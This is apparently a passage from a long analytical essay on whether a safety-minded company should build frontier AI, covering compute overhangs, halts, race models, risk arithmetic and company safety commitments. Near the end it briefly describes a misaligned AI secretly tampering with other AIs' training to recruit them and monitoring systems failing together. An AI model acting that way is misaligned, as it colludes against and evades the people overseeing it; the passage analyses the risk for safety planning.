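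Researchers can sometimes learn from strong models without building them. OpenAI credited its best safety work to "working with" its most capable models, and outside researchers can do the same if a company lets them. How much they can learn depends on the access they get. An ordinary account lets them test how a model behaves, but they need its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to look inside it or retrain it. They may also need the training data and earlier versions to find out why it went wrong.

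Open-weight models provide much of this to everyone, but they are behind the frontier, as are the models that companies sell. 机器之心 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model scoring 181.8 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scores 179.4. By November its best internal model scored 186.3. Researchers limited to public models are therefore at least two months late, and perhaps much later in finding problems that first appear inside the company, where the strongest models help build their successors.

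Amodei wants every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators and let them study the training process as well as finished models. If that happened, a researcher could learn most of the same things without working for a developer, and nobody would need to start another frontier company just to study frontier models. But the companies would still decide how much access to allow, as OpenAI reportedly did when it limited Apollo's pilot.

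Owning the model matters most for acting on what people learn. An evaluator can find a fault, but only the developer can retrain from an earlier stage or decide that the model needs another two months. This is a good reason to want careful people in charge of the strongest models, but a weaker reason to build another one, since evaluators could study those that already exist.

### The case for short timelines

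The overhang argument goes further than the learning argument, because its conclusion is that waiting can itself be dangerous. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone applied them. By using each increase in computing power as it comes, developers advance in many small steps instead of risking one large jump later.

People who think AGI should come soon also argue that an earlier takeoff would be easier to manage. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, most of them Western, and they may be more cautious than the companies that would replace them. Training still takes so much hardware that it is obvious who is doing it. These people concede that a late but gradual takeoff would be better still, since the world would have as much time during the takeoff and more time before it, but they think a late takeoff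 would probably be more abrupt.

Safety-minded researchers are right to prefer a gradual takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers would understand the problem much better during a gradual takeoff, which could make their work several times more valuable. They add that public concern might grow until the world was doing hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can, but should direct their safety research at a fast one, because far less safety work would get done if takeoff were fast.

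Their advice is about how fast takeoff should go, not how soon it should start. Anyone who uses it to argue for an earlier start has to show that giving up time before takeoff adds enough time during it to be worthwhile. Suppose a three-year halt would shorten the following takeoff from four years to two. The world would gain 36 months before takeoff and lose 24 months during it, so the halt would be worthwhile if a month before takeoff were worth more than two-thirds as much as a month during it. If the halt shortened takeoff by only two months, that threshold would fall to one-eighteenth. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a halt would shorten takeoff, or of how much a month before takeoff is worth compared with a month during it.

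The argument also weakens as takeoff gets under way. In 2023 OpenAI could say it was giving up relatively useless time to gain valuable time. If AI is already doing a growing share of AI research, developers who hurry give up valuable time. OpenAI seems to have moved some way toward this view. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

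### What a three-year halt would store up

Suppose the computing power a developer can afford for a single training run grows fourfold a year. If everyone stopped large training runs for three years while chipmakers carried on as before, a developer could then start a run 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large as its last one. By outside estimates, that is about the ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3's. Without the halt, developers would have reached that scale in three yearly steps and could have studied the models in between.

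The example assumes that the halt ends all at once. The rules could instead let training runs grow fourfold at a time, with a year between steps. Developers that followed the rules would then still get their intermediate models, but three years later. The danger would come from a developer that didn't wait, and would grow with every year of the halt.

It also assumes that chip production keeps growing at the same rate even when nobody can use the chips for larger models. Companies buy AI chips because they expect stronger models to earn money. If the halt reduced that growth to 1.5-fold a year, the jump after three years would be about 3.4-fold instead of 64-fold.

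Building early leaves less time before AGI, because each impressive model attracts investment, and some of that money pays for more chips and chip factories. Critics made this point when Altman sought money for chip production, reportedly as much as $7 trillion. If a shortage of chips is what keeps takeoff gradual, a company that believes in the overhang argument has particular reason not to ease the shortage. Altman's defenders replied that developers would use new chips as they arrived and notice problems along the way, so progress would speed up without a sudden jump. That may be right, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that building early provides more time.

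One critic imagined the entire human race sleeping for twenty years and then going back to work. The takeoff would come twenty years later but be just as fast. A delay causes a sudden jump only if some inputs to AI progress keep growing while others stand still, so the danger of a halt depends on which inputs it stops.

In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a reason to check the overhang argument carefully, because the argument implies that the safest thing a company can do is what it already wanted to do, but the comparison doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

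### When better methods matter more than bigger runs

The 64-fold example counts only computing power. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress (better ways of training models) has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

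Much of the progress would then continue during a ban on large training runs, because researchers would keep improving their methods. When the ban ended, they could apply all the improvements to a much larger run. Lorica notes the same problem with a limit on pretraining, because companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

How much they would store up is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and puts the gain at about sixfold a year. A much lower figure follows from small experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the published training methods and the public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times. Together that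 is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Combining each rate with the fourfold growth in computing power gives the jump available after three years:

| What stops for three years | Jump if methods improve sixfold a year | Jump if methods improve 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | about 13,800 times | about 430 times |
| Large runs and research on methods | 64 times | 64 times |
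| Large runs and growth in chip supply | 216 times | about 7 times |
| All three | none | none |

The largest figure is probably too high, since research would slow down without large runs to test ideas on. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. This may partly explain why Patel and Han, whose runs were tiny by frontier standards, found such slow progress. During a halt, researchers would overlook some such techniques because they looked useless. They would keep others without having measured their full effect, so the first large run afterwards could produce a more capable model than expected.

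A halt could also cover research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power raised to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the computing power slows progress by about 27 percent. If AI made research labour ten times as plentiful, a regulator would have to cut research computing power about seventeenfold to keep progress at its old pace. Limits on research would therefore work, but they would have to be severe and get stricter as AI took over more of the labour.

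In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies pass off capability research as safety research. If regulators could enforce such a limit, fewer unused methods for making AI more capable would accumulate during a halt, and researchers could spend that time studying existing models.

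Kaplan's figures make enforcement look harder. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that many plans for an international agreement depend on monitoring the largest groups of chips. If training a frontier model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train a dangerous one. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had said only that most of its models fell below that threshold, and the strongest may have needed more. Even so, every improvement in methods during a halt would reduce how much hardware a cheater needs.

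So better methods make a partial halt more dangerous than the 64-fold example suggests, and a complete halt harder to enforce. These are objections to stopping everyone, and have little to do with whether one careful developer should build. A developer that stops alone creates almost no overhang, because its rivals keep using new chips and methods as they arrive. The exception would be a leader so far ahead that progress at the frontier would stop without it. No developer is in that position in late 2026, when three companies are within a few points of each other.

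## Whether AGI would be built anyway, and what one more careful developer does to the risk

Every reason so far for a careful developer to build AGI assumes that without that developer, AGI would arrive at about the same time and be at least as dangerous. If staying out would delay AGI by ten years, a better filter against weapons misuse would hardly make up for losing those ten years. Somebody will very likely build AGI eventually, which is all some people mean when they say it is coming anyway, but a long delay would still be worth having.

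### How much one developer's absence would delay AGI

Technology doesn't advance on a fixed schedule. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial pressure to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

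These cases are good evidence that societies can slow a technology down, but weaker evidence that one company can, because in most of them regulators, whole professions or public disapproval slowed it. Grace also warns against treating a temporary delay as no delay. A developer that says its absence would change little should therefore be able to estimate how many months of delay it would cause by staying out.

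On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky guesses that if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, the result would be "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". Progress would slow mainly because fewer people were working on it, but the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks such a withdrawal would be bad on balance. He also expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it alone dropped out.

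Public rankings support him, at least for a single company. In late November 2026 the best public model was about three points ahead of the next company's, and Google had recently been gaining around three points a month. Without the leader, the public frontier would have been roughly a month further back. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the ideas companies take from each other and the pressure they put on each other.

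Wiblin replied that Karnofsky's view might have been less true in 2019, when OpenAI and DeepMind were the main developers and leaders at both worried about AGI. Karnofsky agreed that withdrawing ten years ago would have slowed AI more, but he thought the effect would still have been moderate. He also thought people would have done little with the extra time.

His answer leaves open the possibility that AGI is harder to stop now partly because people acted on the belief that nobody could stop it. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave AGI to Google. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reports that Musk later presented his company xAI as a correction to both. Each new developer gave the next one another rival to worry about. A developer that joins today can't undo this, but it should count the competitors it may inspire as a reason against joining.

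### Whether rivals want to slow down

The delay would be longer if rivals slowed down when a competitor dropped out. Many people who worry about AI think rivals would, because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On this view, a developer that races is a bit like someone who litters, since everyone would gain if all the people who reason that way stopped.

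Karnofsky accepts the moral point about litter but denies that it applies to AI. He says too many developers don't believe in the risks or may not care about them. He suspects that some people would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. In his view, these developers aren't racing reluctantly, so he could infer almost nothing about what they would do from his own decision to stop. He compares the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights them off hasn't betrayed anyone.

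Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to people who want their country to race to AGI. In their version, a state gets 3 points if it races alone or if both sides hold back, and 0 if it holds back alone. If both race, each gets 1 point instead of 2, because a mutual race makes catastrophe more likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

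That is true only in the strict sense, because racing still does better than holding back against a rival that races. A state can't do worse by racing unless its choice affects what the rival does. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race.

We can also use their numbers to calculate how large this effect has to be. If the rival races with probability p when the first state races, and with probability q when it holds back, racing is worth 3 − 2p to the first state and restraint is worth 3 − 3q. Restraint is therefore better only if q is less than two-thirds of p. For example, if the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing when the first state races, restraint has to lower that chance to below 60 percent to be the better choice. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of their numbers matters. But if Karnofsky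 is right that p and q are nearly equal for most AI companies, racing is better than restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the effect is large because racing persuades rivals that mutual restraint is hopeless. They write mostly about states, and in 2025 they also argued that a race to AGI had not begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, and Karnofsky describes the companies as close to that kind of rival.

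Several of those companies' leaders have since said they would slow down if others did. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

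Musk's support is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, stated in 2025, that it would be astonishing if Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wanted to slow down. But chief executives can safely promise to honour an agreement if they don't expect one to be reached. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed later that month sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out. The statements make it more plausible that the executives are conditionally willing to slow down, but don't show that they would do so if the conditions were met.

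*Racing to Ruin* explains why sincere developers might still disagree about what kind of game they are in. In its model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm compares how fast its profits would grow if it kept going with the yearly risk of disaster. If its profits would grow by 20 percent a year and the risk is 5 percent, it continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 30 percent, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

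In the high-risk case neither firm wants to race alone, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If each can immediately see what the other does, and both know that they are rational, they stop. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops, and learns of a stop only after a delay. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even when both would have preferred to stop. Karnofsky in effect says that several real companies are the type that never stops, or think the risk is closer to 5 percent than to 30. Evidence of danger could change the minds of companies that underestimate the risk, but not of companies that don't care about it.

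### Models in which somebody wins

Other models relate the number of developers to the danger. The oldest of them, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that the first team to build AGI decides the outcome for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AGI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also share a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

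Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

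s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk at all and four take a 50 percent risk.

More teams usually make this race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

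All the teams in the paper behave alike, so none of them is especially careful. But its rules also allow a calculation for a team that insists on complete safety while the ordinary teams choose their best response to it. With μ and e at 1 and no information about capability, the results are:

| Teams in the race | Safe team's chance of winning | Risk if an ordinary team wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
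| One ordinary | no safe team | 0% | 0% |
| Two ordinary | no safe team | 50% | 50% |
| One ordinary, one safe | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Two ordinary, one safe | 4% | 52% | 50% |

Replacing one of two ordinary teams with a safe one cuts the risk from 50 to 12 percent, partly because the remaining ordinary team faces a slower rival and can be more careful. Adding a safe team to two ordinary ones barely changes the risk. The safe team wins only 4 percent of the time, and its presence makes the other two slightly more reckless, which cancels out the benefit. If there were only one ordinary team, adding a safe competitor would raise the risk from zero to 12 percent.

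So even in a race with one winner, it matters a good deal whether the careful developer replaces a careless one or joins as an extra competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

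Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on.

A cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, so the paper doesn't conclude that every newcomer does harm. A careful private company is in a harder position because it has to earn money and attract investors. It may also draw new money into the industry instead of taking resources from careless rivals, so the pool of resources, which is fixed in the model, may grow.

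Tan studies the last moment of a race between two countries or companies, when each has to decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, p the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each side if it isn't, I the cost of deploying it and S the share of the value that goes to the side that comes second. The payoffs are then:

- for the first to deploy: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
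- for the other side: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected damage, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when each side compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)p), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the winner gets everything, and take invented values of 1 for I, 100 for D and 90 percent for p. Deploying first is better than letting the other side do so once V exceeds about 1.1, but it has a positive expected value only if V exceeds about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 5, for example, the first to deploy can expect to lose 6.5 and the other side to lose 10, so both would rather go first even though both expect to lose.

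In the model, a developer's concern for safety can also make it race harder. If a developer thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first is worth an extra D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example, a developer that rates its own chance of being safe at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 gets a premium of 10, so it would deploy first even if AGI had no other value to it. The premium grows with the damage the developer expects from a failure, and both sides can have one, because each can believe it is the safer one.

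The damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys immediately. If both might wait, then waiting could prevent the disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again. The model assumes that AGI would arrive anyway, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Tan notes that in a different model, where the players choose before the race begins, they can sustain restraint if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first.

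### When nobody wins outright

In a gradual takeoff, the second developer may get nearly as much as the first. Under Tan's formula, if the second developer gets a quarter of the value, the threshold for going first doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. If it gets 45 percent, the threshold rises to about 11, and if the two share equally, neither ever gains by going first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has more than two developers and no strict winner. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. One company wins an extra commercial prize, but arriving early only improves its odds. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the others keep part of their business if they lose. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

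Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies in the paper's main example, the figure is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule bound all three, the figure would be only 0.25 percent, since none of them could gain or lose the prize by waiting and together they would count the whole hazard.

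The hurdle falls to 5.0 percent with two companies and rises to 10.6 percent with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The 75 percent is a model input taken from a published scenario, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also gives some reason to think that abstaining can make a substantial difference. In its model of three companies, if one almost stops its capabilities research, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. Most of this reduction comes from removing the company's own share of the hazard, which the model assumes to be as large as each rival's. A company that was already much safer than its rivals would reduce the risk less by abstaining.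 Rivals also don't always slow down in response. When one company slows down a little, the others do the same if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small.

A gradual takeoff intensifies the race to AGI only if it attracts enough new competitors to outweigh the smaller reward for winning. People often say it makes competition worse, since AI earns money well before AGI arrives, giving more companies the reason and the means to join. Established companies also have more revenue to protect, and may resist a 10 percent safety tax that a small research laboratory would have accepted. But being first is worth less if rivals are close behind and customers can easily switch. In the formula above, halving κ lowers the hurdle for three companies from 8.3 percent to 4.5 percent and the risk to 49 percent. It would then take about seven companies to bring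 the hurdle back to 8.3 percent.

A gradual takeoff also gives companies repeated chances to respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms in a race with no end point, where each can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. Suppose the two firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as capability could. Both firms then prefer keeping pace with safety to racing if the risk of disaster from racing is above 10 percent a year. They may still race, because each can gain by getting ahead of the other. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

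A careful developer could do the most good in that middle range, by being one of the firms that others can trust to hold back. But the model includes only two firms, and both have the same view of the danger. A third developer that thinks the risk is low would still have reason to race.

### What one more developer adds

Two simple calculations show how much depends on whether there is a winner. Suppose first that one developer's AGI decides the outcome and that existing developers would each carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if they won. A careful newcomer has a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent chance of winning. The total risk falls from 30 percent to

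0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

If the newcomer makes its rivals hurry, the rivals become more dangerous in the 80 percent of cases where they still win. The benefit of the newcomer's entry is gone once their risk reaches 35 percent, and above that its entry is harmful. The increase in risk needed to cancel the benefit shrinks quickly as the newcomer's chance of winning falls. With a 4 percent chance, like the safe team's against two ordinary ones, a rise in the rivals' risk from 30 percent to 31 would make entry harmful.

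Now suppose that nobody wins. Four rivals each build AGI, each has an independent 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and any failure is fatal. A fifth developer joins them:

| Developers | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Four rivals at 8% | 28.4% |
| Four at 8%, and a careful fifth at 3% | 30.5% |
| Four at 8%, and a careless fifth at 8% | 34.1% |
| Four at 9%, and a careful fifth at 3% | 33.5% |
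| Four at 7.3%, and a careful fifth at 3% | 28.4% |

The careful developer is by far the safest of the five, but it still adds to the total risk. Even if its AGI were perfectly safe, the total would stay at 28.4 percent. Its caution reduces the risk only if its presence keeps out a careless fifth developer. Karnofsky instead expects that when careful people leave, existing rivals would absorb the money and talent.

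So without a winner, a careful developer has to justify its entry mainly by its effect on others. The effect doesn't have to be very large. The developer makes up for its own risk if it lowers the risk from each of the other four from 8 percent to about 7.3, or persuades a single rival to go from 8 percent to about 5. But if its presence pushes the four from 8 percent to 9, the total risk rises to 33.5 percent, almost as high as if the fifth developer had been careless. The developer has to count both kinds of effect, because rivals that copy its filters may also train their next model sooner to keep up with it.

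Aligned systems might also limit the damage from other developers' failures, as Karnofsky hoped in his conversation with 80,000 Hours. If the careful developer's systems stopped one in eleven otherwise fatal failures, its entry would leave the total risk about the same, even if its rivals behaved no differently. If they stopped half, the total risk would fall to 17.6 percent. Only the failures that nobody else would have stopped count towards this benefit, and the developer's systems need enough computing power and access to act in time.

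Containment works against only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and alignment by itself removes only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AGI. The other four are people misusing an obedient AGI, a preventive war by a country that expects to lose the race, the gradual breakdown of institutions, and a slow, unintended transfer of power from people to AI. An AI that watches for misaligned systems would do little about such a war.

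The careful developer's system could also fail at the same time as the systems it monitors. Karnofsky imagines a misaligned AI that quietly tampers with the training of other AIs to bring them over to its side, and he thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over. Even without tampering, developers that use similar methods may make the same mistakes. Suppose the four rivals' systems all fail together in 8 of every 100 cases, and the careful developer's system fails in 3 of those 8 and in no others. Adding it then creates no new risk. It would still work in the other 5 cases, but even if it always contained the rivals' systems in those cases, the total risk would fall only from 8 percent to 3 percent.

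## When a careful developer should slow down or stop

A developer may build AGI because it thinks the outcome would be worse if it stayed out, but that reason can stop applying. Its releases may speed up rivals more than its example improves their practices, or its models may become too dangerous for its safeguards. If it takes its own reasons seriously, it should be able to say in advance what would make it slow down or stop.

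A careful developer could promise to stop if its models pass a danger threshold before adequate protections are ready, even if its rivals continue. It could promise to slow down if its rivals do, or to stop competing and help a rival that is closer to building AGI safely. Anthropic began by promising to stop even if its rivals continued, and now mostly makes promises that depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a rival in the right circumstances.

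### The promise to stop alone

Anthropic's September 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped protections into sets called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready before the next level.

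The promise was less definite than it sounds, because Anthropic had defined the early levels in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more about the models. For the most dangerous models, it had promised to wait for protections that nobody had yet specified.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding protections are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

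Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

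Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its ambiguous thresholds had weakened its case for asking others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for instance, calls the top level of its five-level security scale "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

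The claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe needs more support than Anthropic gives it. In the earlier example of six developers, five careless and one careful, the total risk is 85 percent. If the careful developer stops, the risk falls to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Stopping makes things worse only if the developer influenced the other five or contained their failures enough to outweigh its own risk. It would also have to lose that influence by pausing, which is plausible for a two-year pause but much less so for a two-month one.

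Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders see Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as a breach of trust. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business. The timing partly supports them. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected pausing to become expensive. On the other hand, a promise the company would not have kept gave people false assurance, and withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it quietly.

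### Promises that depend on rivals

The February policy still contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
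| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the other two, and people who expect a gradual takeoff expect it to arise. In late 2026, with three companies' best models within a few points of each other, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a comparable model. It would also have trouble showing that every rival was safe. So the promises to delay apply least in a gradual takeoff, where winning the race is also hardest to defend as a reason for building AGI.

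Suppose Google and OpenAI adopted the same promise to match safe rivals. If two of the three companies could show that their models were safe, the third would have to catch up, so the promise can stop a straggler from undercutting the others. But if none of them could, none would have to wait, because the promise binds a company only after others have shown that their models are safe.

Anthropic does have to be open about using its rivals to justify going ahead. If it believes that the risk from AI systems like its own is high and goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must use its regular risk report to compare its protections with theirs and describe what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report. Anthropic had revised the policy three more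 times by the end of May.

### Helping a rival that is closer

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to assist a careful rival with similar values if that rival comes close to building AGI first, which goes further than slowing down. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause addresses the worry that late-stage competition would leave no time for safety. If two careful projects merge, neither has to cut corners to beat the other, and the combined project has more people and computing power. The clause also tests whether a developer wants AGI to be safe or wants to be the one to build it.

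But OpenAI's condition is easy to recognise only when one project is clearly ahead. If three companies each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, it isn't obvious that any of them will do so "before we do", and each could expect the others to help it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, and it could say no to any rival whose views on safety, openness or government differed from its own. Even if it decided that a rival did share its values, helping might mean giving up products and staff that investors had paid for, and leaving one company with much more power.

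OpenAI's more recent statements describe cooperation in looser terms. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He didn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing, but he also didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter. The newer statement is more realistic when several companies are close, since it allows all of them to wait together. But it doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, so nobody could accuse OpenAI of having missed the trigger. Altman also promised to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which would be hard to reconcile with combining all efforts into a single project.

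### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

All of these promises leave the developer to judge its own case. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can always find a reason to continue. If it is ahead, it can argue that a careful company should stay in the lead, and if it is behind, that it has to catch up so that a careless company doesn't win. If it discovers that its models are dangerous, it can say it needs to study them more closely, which takes stronger models and more revenue.

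Honest mistakes would cause trouble even if nobody reasoned this way. Suppose five developers all run an unacceptable risk, and each would stop if it knew. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly judging its risk acceptable, the chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. When the others learn that a rival is going ahead, any that promised to stop only if everyone did may continue too.

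This doesn't show that the developers are equally dangerous, since one of them may be more careful than the others. But a developer's sincere belief that it is careful is poor evidence that it is, because careless developers may be just as sincere. A stopping condition is more useful if people outside the company can tell when it has been met. Under the February policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must comment on a fuller version. The reviewer can publicly disagree with Anthropic but can't make it stop.

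### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 many employees of AI companies began asking for outside limits on all the companies. More than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relays how Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to refusing to bolt on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until somebody can switch the engine off. People who want better chatbots and medicines soon can therefore support pacing, as long as they don't want superintelligence by next year.

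Amodei endorsed the idea in September. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His other reason was an incident that METR had investigated in August, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

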